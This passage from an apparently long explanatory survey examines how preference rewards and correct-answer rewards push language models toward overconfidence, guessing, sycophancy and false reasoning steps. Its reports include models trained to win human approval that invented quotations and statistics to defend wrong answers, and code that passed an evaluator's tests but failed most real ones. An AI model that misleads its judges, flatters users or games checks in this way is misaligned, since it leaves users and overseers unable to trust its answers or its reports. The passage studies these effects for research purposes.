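The weight $\beta$ sets how much the model pays for moving away from its starting point. The best possible model has an exact formula:

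$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

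Suppose the starting model gives the true, hedged answer 60% of the time and the false, confident one 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The formula multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\text{hedged: } 0.6\,e^{4} \approx 32.8, \qquad \text{confident: } 0.4\,e^{6} \approx 161.4$$

The false answer's share is 161.4 / (32.8 + 161.4), or about 83%. A preference of 62 to 38 has turned a model that usually gave the true answer into one that gives the false answer five times out of six. The result depends heavily on the penalty weight:

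| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of the false, confident answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

Real models choose among a vast number of answers, and training may stop well short of the optimum, but the example shows that the KL penalty only limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. If the starting model had usually given the false answer, the penalty would have helped preserve it.

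DPO trains toward the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

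$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

If 62% of raters choose the chemist's false birth date, this loss is also lowest when the model gives that date 83% of the time. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't remove a bias that is already in the raters' choices.

### What raters can check

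Raters can reward truth only if they recognise it, and this is hard even in good conditions. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens. They could consult the passage, saw only two possible answers and earned more for correct judgments. Before the model had any preference training, they were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People who rate chatbot answers often spend about a minute on each, with no passage to consult.

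Raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by other signs. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or in agreement with them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong contributions when these were unhedged, and 34% when the researchers added hedges to the wrong contributions only. Acceptance of correct contributions hardly changed. The hedges therefore helped users reject errors, but a model trained to win acceptance would learn to omit them, because they lowered acceptance by 25 percentage points in the cases where hedging was warranted. The figures rest on only 36 hedged contributions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

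### Longer answers

The best-known bias in preference rewards is toward length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama 7B with preference rewards on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped answers of similar length and compared scores within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded getting close to a target length. The win rates in the table are against the SFT model, with language models simulating human judges.

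| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with preference reward | Win rate with length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that ignored the content of the answers worked about as well as one learned from preferences. But it must have changed more than their length, because picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model did clearly worse on two of the datasets.

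The reward models seem to have learned little from some of the data except to favour longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs for length, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

Rewards from human preferences don't measure whether an answer is true. A longer answer may be more informative, but it can also contain more false claims. FLAME used factual preference pairs to address this concern.

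Several newer reward models penalise long answers instead of favouring them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, they wrote a short correct solution, a long correct one and a wrong one, then checked how often each model scored a correct solution above the wrong one. The fifth model, an older one based on DeBERTa, gave higher scores to the long solutions. Several of the newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes ranking a long correct answer below a short wrong one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

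*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias in a reward shifts training pressure toward other biases. It also cites evidence that models can write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they hedge more. A reward that penalises length might therefore also discourage hedging. Testing this directly would require holding the rest of the answer constant.

### Confident answers

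In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects rewards. They took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. A model trained with DPO showed the same preference when the researchers used the formula above to calculate a reward from its probabilities.

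The bias also seems to affect the models trained on these rewards. The models that Leng and colleagues examined gave a range of confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions before preference training, and mostly high scores afterwards. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4 became less well calibrated during post-training. Leng and colleagues also retrained a reward model to prefer low confidence on rejected answers. The language models they trained with it had lower calibration error than those trained with the ordinary reward, and about the same accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that the reward causes some of the overconfidence.

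Few people end a sentence with "Confidence: 9", so Fein and colleagues also tried ordinary hedges. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. A reward model that can answer the question should rank the four versions like this:

$$r(\text{right, direct}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

All five reward models got the last comparison backwards, scoring a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. Current reward models could therefore realistically score a false date above a true but hedged answer, as in the chemist example.

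This bias turned out to be easy to reduce. The researchers averaged the reward model's internal states for hedged and for direct answers and took the difference, which gives a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from each internal state $h$:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

After this change, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions they could answer correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. So the models must already have contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general preference for directness had outweighed it. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected reward, so it is unclear how much doing so would improve the model's answers.

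### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examined another bias. According to Fein and colleagues' summary, it found that preference models often favour answers that agree with the user over correct ones. If a user writes "I think it was 1881, is that right?", the language model may therefore say yes even when it has learned a different date.

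Fein and colleagues ran their own test of this bias, using only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then had the user suggest an answer and recorded how often the reward model scored that answer highest. An ideal reward model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
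|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The two Skywork-Qwen models were trained the same way, but the larger one was much harder to mislead. The older model followed right suggestions no more often than wrong ones, so any added text may have disrupted its answers. The AllenAI model shows deference more clearly, because it followed nearly all the right suggestions and most of the wrong ones.

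Removing a single direction from the reward models' internal states did not solve this problem. It could not lower the scores for agreeing with users' wrong suggestions without also lowering the scores for agreeing with right ones, or causing some other loss. Agreement is harder to correct than hedging because users are often right, and a good answer should agree with them when they are.

### Training a model to persuade its judges

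Biased scores affect users only if training passes the bias on to the language model. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens, using human evaluators. For question answering, they trained Llama 2 7B to choose one of two answers about a passage and argue for it. One reward model had learned from human judgments of such arguments, and another from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B on a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each program, which imitated how the evaluators checked code. The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training.

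| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

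The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. One backed a wrong claim about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the models also invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments switched from one answer to the other. In programming, a trained model wrote a faulty program that passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same task passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

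Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the others, and most evaluators made more errors when judging the trained models' answers. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more correct, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

The question-answering results have a serious flaw, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward models, which did not receive the passage, could not identify correct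 answers either, so the language model could learn almost nothing except how to persuade.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the run with the task-specific reward, which had produced the 58.5% error rate. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

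According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The published paper doesn't mention that information was missing, so its claim to have used an ordinary training setup is hard to accept. But the experiment still covers a common situation, in which a model can't give the chemist's birth date because it never learned it, and the rater can't reward the right date without looking it up. The original results suggest what a model learns when this is true of most of its training questions. They are weak evidence about preference training in which the model can often find the right answer and the reward can often distinguish it from wrong ones.

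Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a related change in *Machine Bullshit*, which takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They measured this indifference by comparing what a model believes, as read from its probabilities, with what it claims to the user:

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - \bigl|\,\text{correlation}(\text{belief},\ \text{claim})\,\bigr|$$

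The index is 0 if a model's claims match its beliefs exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A model that always stated the opposite of its beliefs would also score 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues report that RLHF raised the index and made misleading half-truths and unverified claims more common. A model changed in this way has not necessarily forgotten anything. Retraining it on old facts would do little good, since the fault lies in what it asserts.

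### Whether preference training lowers truthfulness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, separated the effect of preference training from that of the SFT before it. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters (three Pythia models and Llama 7B) on Anthropic's public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO and, in a separate run, with the older reinforcement learning method PPO (proximal policy optimization). They tested each version on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, and had the models pick from four or five options.

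They report that accuracy fell by an average of 25%, but they write in their chart's caption that truthfulness "slightly decreases". The two are consistent if the 25% is relative, so that an accuracy of 40%, for example, would drop to 30%. Their other summary figures support this reading. They report a 31% improvement on an ethics test where the error rate fell from 56.8% to an average of 39.3%, which is a drop of 17.5 points, or 31% in relative terms. They also report a 150% increase in a bias score that can't go above 1, which makes sense only as a relative change.

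SFT caused most of the fall in truthfulness and most of the increase in how often the models agreed with stereotyped statements. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju attribute the increase to a tendency to agree with users. The paper is therefore better evidence about training on preferred answers than about optimising a preference reward. The test may also have been hard for such small models for reasons unrelated to truth. In the paper's example, the model gave the number of one option followed by the text of another.

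Larger models have shown the opposite result. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) reported that its preference-trained models gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising a text. However, the version trained only with SFT made up information even less often, so the preference stage reversed part of that improvement. TruthfulQA also favours preference training, because raters are more likely to recognise a familiar misconception than a wrong date for an obscure chemist, and training on their choices can therefore teach a model to avoid the misconception.

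Other results also suggest that preference training need not reduce accuracy. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO worsened calibration but generally improved accuracy. The larger Olmo 3 Think model also improved on PopQA during DPO, perhaps because the preferred answers in its training data came from a much stronger model than the rejected ones and were more accurate on average.

Researchers who trained language models on biased rewards mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, several of them from 2023, so their exact figures are unlikely to hold for today's largest models. The length bias can even reverse, as Fein and colleagues found. The biases toward confidence and agreement are more likely to carry over, because they persist in recent reward models. But the recent reward models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and a developer can offset their biases with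 other rewards or later stages of training.

Models usually don't hedge when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were still somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. These figures come from finished models. To find out how much of this overconfidence comes from preference rewards, researchers would have to compare the same models before and after training on those rewards.

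## How rewards for correct answers encourage guessing and reinforce false reasoning steps

A reward for correct answers avoids the main weakness of human raters, who can be swayed by false answers that sound precise. A model that gives a false birth date for an obscure chemist gets no reward. But it also gets no reward for answering "I don't know", so it loses nothing by guessing.

The reward also depends only on the final answer. If the reasoning contains a false statement but the final answer is right, training makes the false statement more likely too. Experiments on models of up to 30 billion parameters support both concerns, but they don't measure how often the models make false statements in ordinary use.

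### Why base models make false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that grading rewards guessing. It first explains why a base model makes false statements even if its training text contains none.

Their argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. In its simplest form, the main result is

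$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text made up of those statements.

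Suppose the question is which day of the year the chemist was born, and the model has learned nothing about it. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them. It is correct to reject the wrong dates, but it also rejects the right date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is 0.5. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that names a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

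The proof has two parts, one for each kind of misclassification. The first kind is an error above the threshold, which the model produces with a probability of more than $1/|E|$ but which makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$. The second kind is a valid statement below the threshold. These valid statements make up some share of the training text, and a calibrated model must give about the same total probability to all statements below the threshold. Each valid one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the total, and the rest must go to errors.

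Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down or up would reduce the training loss.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays do, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the model has memorised every birthday that appears once, because the share of such birthdays is a good estimate, by a method due to Alan Turing, of how often the model will be asked about a birthday that never appeared. The full bound also subtracts correction terms, the largest of which is usually $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With a million examples this term is about 12 points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is nearer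 8% than 20%. With 100 million examples the term falls to 1.5 points.

Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The answer can be found by counting the letters in the word, but the model reads text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. Post-training can therefore remove some errors that a base model makes.

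### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could also teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability $c$ of being right, guessing earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore better whenever $c$ is above zero.

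This kind of scoring is common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks, and nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers out of 10. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with problems such as factual errors. "I don't know" could therefore still score below a hallucination.

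Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score from answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that penalty would put the break-even point at two thirds.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 would then score

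$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

on average, so it should abstain. At a confidence of 0.9, answering earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average.

The rule can reverse a ranking. In the example that introduced the measures of error, the model answered 45 questions correctly and 15 wrongly before training, and declined 40. After training, it answered 55 correctly and 45 wrongly, and declined none.

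| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | −80 |

The table keeps the answers the same at every threshold, but a model that used the instructions well would decline more questions as the threshold rose.

The SAT, the American university entrance test, used to penalise wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question, and using penalties in mainstream benchmarks, not just in special tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, the best model depends on which penalty the test designers chose, but if the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. They call this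 behavioural calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking it to state a probability.

### Objections to the guessing account

Several writers have claimed that hallucinations are inevitable, which would limit what any scoring rule could do. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. This is consistent with their bound, because such a program would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, and $\delta$ would be large. The example answers the strict claim, but they also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. In practice, a model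 that avoids every false statement might therefore have to withhold many useful ones.

Search tools can supply missing facts, but they don't fully solve the problem, because a search sometimes finds nothing conclusive and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess in that case.

The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude. They treat a date that is off by a day the same as one off by a century, and a biography with one slip the same as an entirely invented one. A model can also express doubt in better ways than saying "I don't know", such as leaving out a detail or asking a question. Kalai and colleagues accept these points and defend the rule as a practical improvement on grading that makes no allowance for doubt.

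A more serious limitation of penalising wrong answers is that some of them aren't guesses. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which a tempting option can't work. For example, should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there. The error rates of the four models tested were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These models probably knew that a car wash requires a car. If a model is confident in such an answer, a penalty gives it no reason to abstain. The penalty helps only when the model can tell that it may be wrong, and preference training can weaken that ability by making models overconfident.

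It is also unclear how strongly benchmarks shape what models do. Kalai and colleagues prove which answer maximises a score, but they report no training experiments. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined about 15% of the questions in Pletenev and colleagues' test before they fine-tuned it. A model shaped only by benchmark scores would never abstain, so other parts of post-training must have taught Llama to decline.

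### How reinforcement learning treats abstention

Benchmarks influence a model only through its developers' choices. In reinforcement learning with a correct-answer reward, the same scoring directly determines how the weights change. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each attempt $i$ at a question an advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with those of all the model's attempts at that question:

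$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The effect is stronger when the advantage is larger.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the chemist's birth date. Two are right, three are wrong and three are "I don't know". The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. This gives

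$$\text{right: } \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad \text{wrong or abstained: } \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training therefore pushes each "I don't know" down as hard as each false date. The size of the push depends on how many attempts were right:

| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong answer or abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
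| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None |

If every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore discourages abstaining only through questions that the model can sometimes get right. This would do little harm if the model only attempted more questions like these, where it often has some relevant knowledge, but much more if it also stopped abstaining on questions it has no chance of answering.

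### Refusing questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with unanswerable questions. They trained four models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They used PPO, which estimates advantages differently from GRPO, but the reward had the same flaw.

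To make unanswerable problems, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini alter ordinary ones, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. In one problem, a number is erased from a series of consecutive whole numbers, the remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. If the series starts at 1, the answer is 7. The altered version leaves out the starting point, so other answers are possible, such as 37 if the series starts at 27. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

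Refusal rates fell for all four models. On UMWP, a set of human-labelled unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax". The models were already poor at refusing, and training made them worse. The test may understate refusals because it counts only the exact reply "I don't know" as the final answer. A model that explained in other words what was missing would not get credit.

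The larger version of Olmo 3 Think did worse on PopQA after reinforcement learning. These results suggest that lost facts or poorer retrieval are more likely explanations than an increase in declined questions, because rewarding correct answers encourages guessing.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the answer "I don't know" on those. The table compares models trained without and with these problems. SelfAware consists of questions such as where all aliens are located. The last column is an average calculated from the published scores on five mathematics tests.

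| Model | Refused on UMWP | Refused on SelfAware | Accuracy on answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

For three of the models, this is a very large improvement, with a loss of 2 to 4 points of accuracy. Some individual losses were larger. On AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 57% to 47%. This model also needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to refuse reliably. Raising the share to 50% reduced the other models' accuracy further, and Llama's average fell from about 36% to 25%.

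This reward should be expected to lower accuracy somewhat. On an ordinary problem, a wrong answer and "I don't know" still earn 0. But the model now earns more on average by abstaining whenever the chance that a problem is unanswerable is higher than its own chance of answering correctly. If it has a 5% chance of solving a very hard problem and can't tell whether the problem is one of the altered 10%, abstaining is the better choice, even though the problem probably has an answer.

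Faulty labels may add to the loss. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged 86.9% of o3-mini's alterations to be correct. If the training data was similar, about one in eight of its "unanswerable" problems was faulty. When a faulty problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for refusing to solve it. The alterations were also difficult to check, and the two reviewers' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

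Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, even outside mathematics. The evidence is weak because all five tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so they did not measure how often the models refused factual questions that have answers. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score of 99% does not show that it can tell which questions it can answer. Refusing answerable questions is a real risk, since the Recall Rewrite model described earlier refused more unanswerable questions but also nearly half of the answerable ones.

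Refusing a question that nobody could answer is also different from refusing one that the model itself can't answer correctly. The question about the chemist's birth date, for example, has a definite answer. To show that training on altered mathematics problems helps with such questions, researchers would have to test the models on factual questions they can answer correctly and ones they can't, and count the refusals on each.

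### Rewarding false statements along the way

A model can reach a correct final answer after bad reasoning. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole text of an attempt, so it reinforces a false statement in the reasoning as much as the correct answer at the end. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the highest mountain, places Mount Everest in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Training makes the Arizona claim more likely along with the rest of the text.

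To test whether models retain such claims, they trained six Qwen and Olmo models on two sets of questions. For TriviaQA, they started from the developers' finished models. For QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, they first trained base models on the texts. The models then had to answer from memory, making eight attempts at each of about 3,600 questions. The reward depended on the final answer and its format.

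GPT-4.1-mini picked out false statements from attempts with right answers by checking them against the story or the web. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of the statements it flagged on TriviaQA and found that 98% were false. Depending on the model and dataset, 27% to 55% of the sentences in a sample of reasoning that led to right answers contained a false statement.

The researchers turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question. For the Everest claim, the question would ask where the mountain is and offer Arizona and three other places. They put the question to versions of the model saved at nine points, one before reinforcement learning and eight during it, and calculated a memorisation score:

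$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h)$$

Here $M_p$ is the last saved version before the model trained on the false statement $h$, and $M_T$ is the final version. The value of $a$ is 1 if the version picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. If the last version before training on the Arizona claim picks another place, and three of the five later versions pick Arizona, the score is 3/5 − 0 = 0.6, or 60 points. If the model already picked the false statement before training on it and every later version picks it too, the score is zero.

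They repeated the procedure for false statements from questions the model never trained on, and for those from attempts that ended in a wrong answer. In another version of the test, "None of the above" replaced one of the options. The table averages the results over the six models and two datasets. The middle row is calculated from the published scores.

| Source of the false statement | Change in picking it | Change in picking "None of the above" |
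|---|---|---|
| Training attempts with a right answer | +4.83 points | −7.23 points |
| Training attempts with a wrong answer | −1.08 points | +7.94 points |
| Questions not used in training | +0.17 points | −0.07 points |

The comparison with questions not used in training makes it unlikely that the models just became more certain about everything. The middle row is the better control, because those false statements also came from training questions. The models favored them slightly less after training, which suggests that the reward for the final answer causes the effect.

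The same row also weakens the more pessimistic interpretation of the study, because training discourages the false statements that lead to wrong answers. The model picks "None of the above" more often when those statements appear again. Atmakuru and Goyal do not determine whether the models ended up with more or fewer false beliefs overall. Accuracy on new questions rose by about 9 points for QuALITY and 3 for TriviaQA over two passes through the training data.

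### What the multiple-choice test measures

The test offers a model its own false statement and three alternatives, and the true answer is usually missing, so a rise of 4.83 points does not mean that the models stated 4.83% more falsehoods. Choosing Arizona over three other wrong places doesn't show that the model would name Arizona if someone simply asked where Everest is. Only the change over time is informative, because even before training on the statements, the models picked them 35–48% of the time on TriviaQA and 61–80% on QuALITY, compared with 25% for random choice. Atmakuru and Goyal say that these figures are not rates of hallucination in free-form answers.

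Picking "None of the above" amounts to claiming that the other options are wrong, so it is not quite the same as abstaining with "I don't know", which makes no claim about them. The fall of 7.23 points shows that the models became less likely to reject a particular falsehood, but not how often they would decline to answer an ordinary question.

Two further checks come closer to ordinary use. First, the researchers measured the probability of each false statement given only the original question, with no options. This probability rose sharply after the model trained on the statement and stayed higher, while statements from unused questions showed no comparable rise. Second, they inspected 200 of the TriviaQA tests by hand and found 39 that happened to include the true answer among the options. In this small sample, the model chose the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after,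 while its choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14.

### Retracted statements and hard questions

The model retained false statements it had retracted about as strongly as those it had not. On TriviaQA, the average memorisation score was 3.8 points for retracted statements and 3.9 for the others. The labels were 87% accurate for retracted statements and 91% accurate for the others, and these errors would hide part of any difference. But the result is what GRPO should produce, because it assigns the same advantage to every part of an attempt. Training also reinforces the retraction, so the model might still correct itself when it has room to reason.

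False statements from the hardest questions had the highest scores, which the formula for the advantage may explain. When only one attempt in eight is right, that attempt's advantage is 2.65, about seven times what each correct attempt gets when seven are right. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning behind a lucky guess most strongly when the question is hard. This can be useful in mathematics, where the rare success may contain a method that works on other problems, but a lucky guess at an isolated fact teaches no such method.

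The usual adjustments to training made little difference. A small KL penalty lowered QuALITY scores by about half a point on average. PPO and GRPO gave similar results, as expected when both use the same reward. The effect did not fade during a second pass through the data.

Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would address the cause more directly, but it is hard to decide what to penalise. A model that proposes Arizona and then rejects it has reasoned correctly, but the study suggests that the rejected claim does as much harm as any other. If training penalised every false sentence, the model might stop trying out ideas that it could later reject, and doing so is much of why long reasoning helps in mathematics and programming.

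## How rewards can be changed to penalise false claims

A reward for correct answers gives "I don't know" the same score as a false answer, and it reinforces a false reasoning step whenever the final answer is right. Researchers have tried several changes to the reward to fix these problems. The best changes cut false answers by more than half, but mostly because the models declined more questions or made fewer claims. The results also depend heavily on how accurately the checker grades answers.

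### Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer

The simplest change is a reward with three levels, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *TruthRL*:

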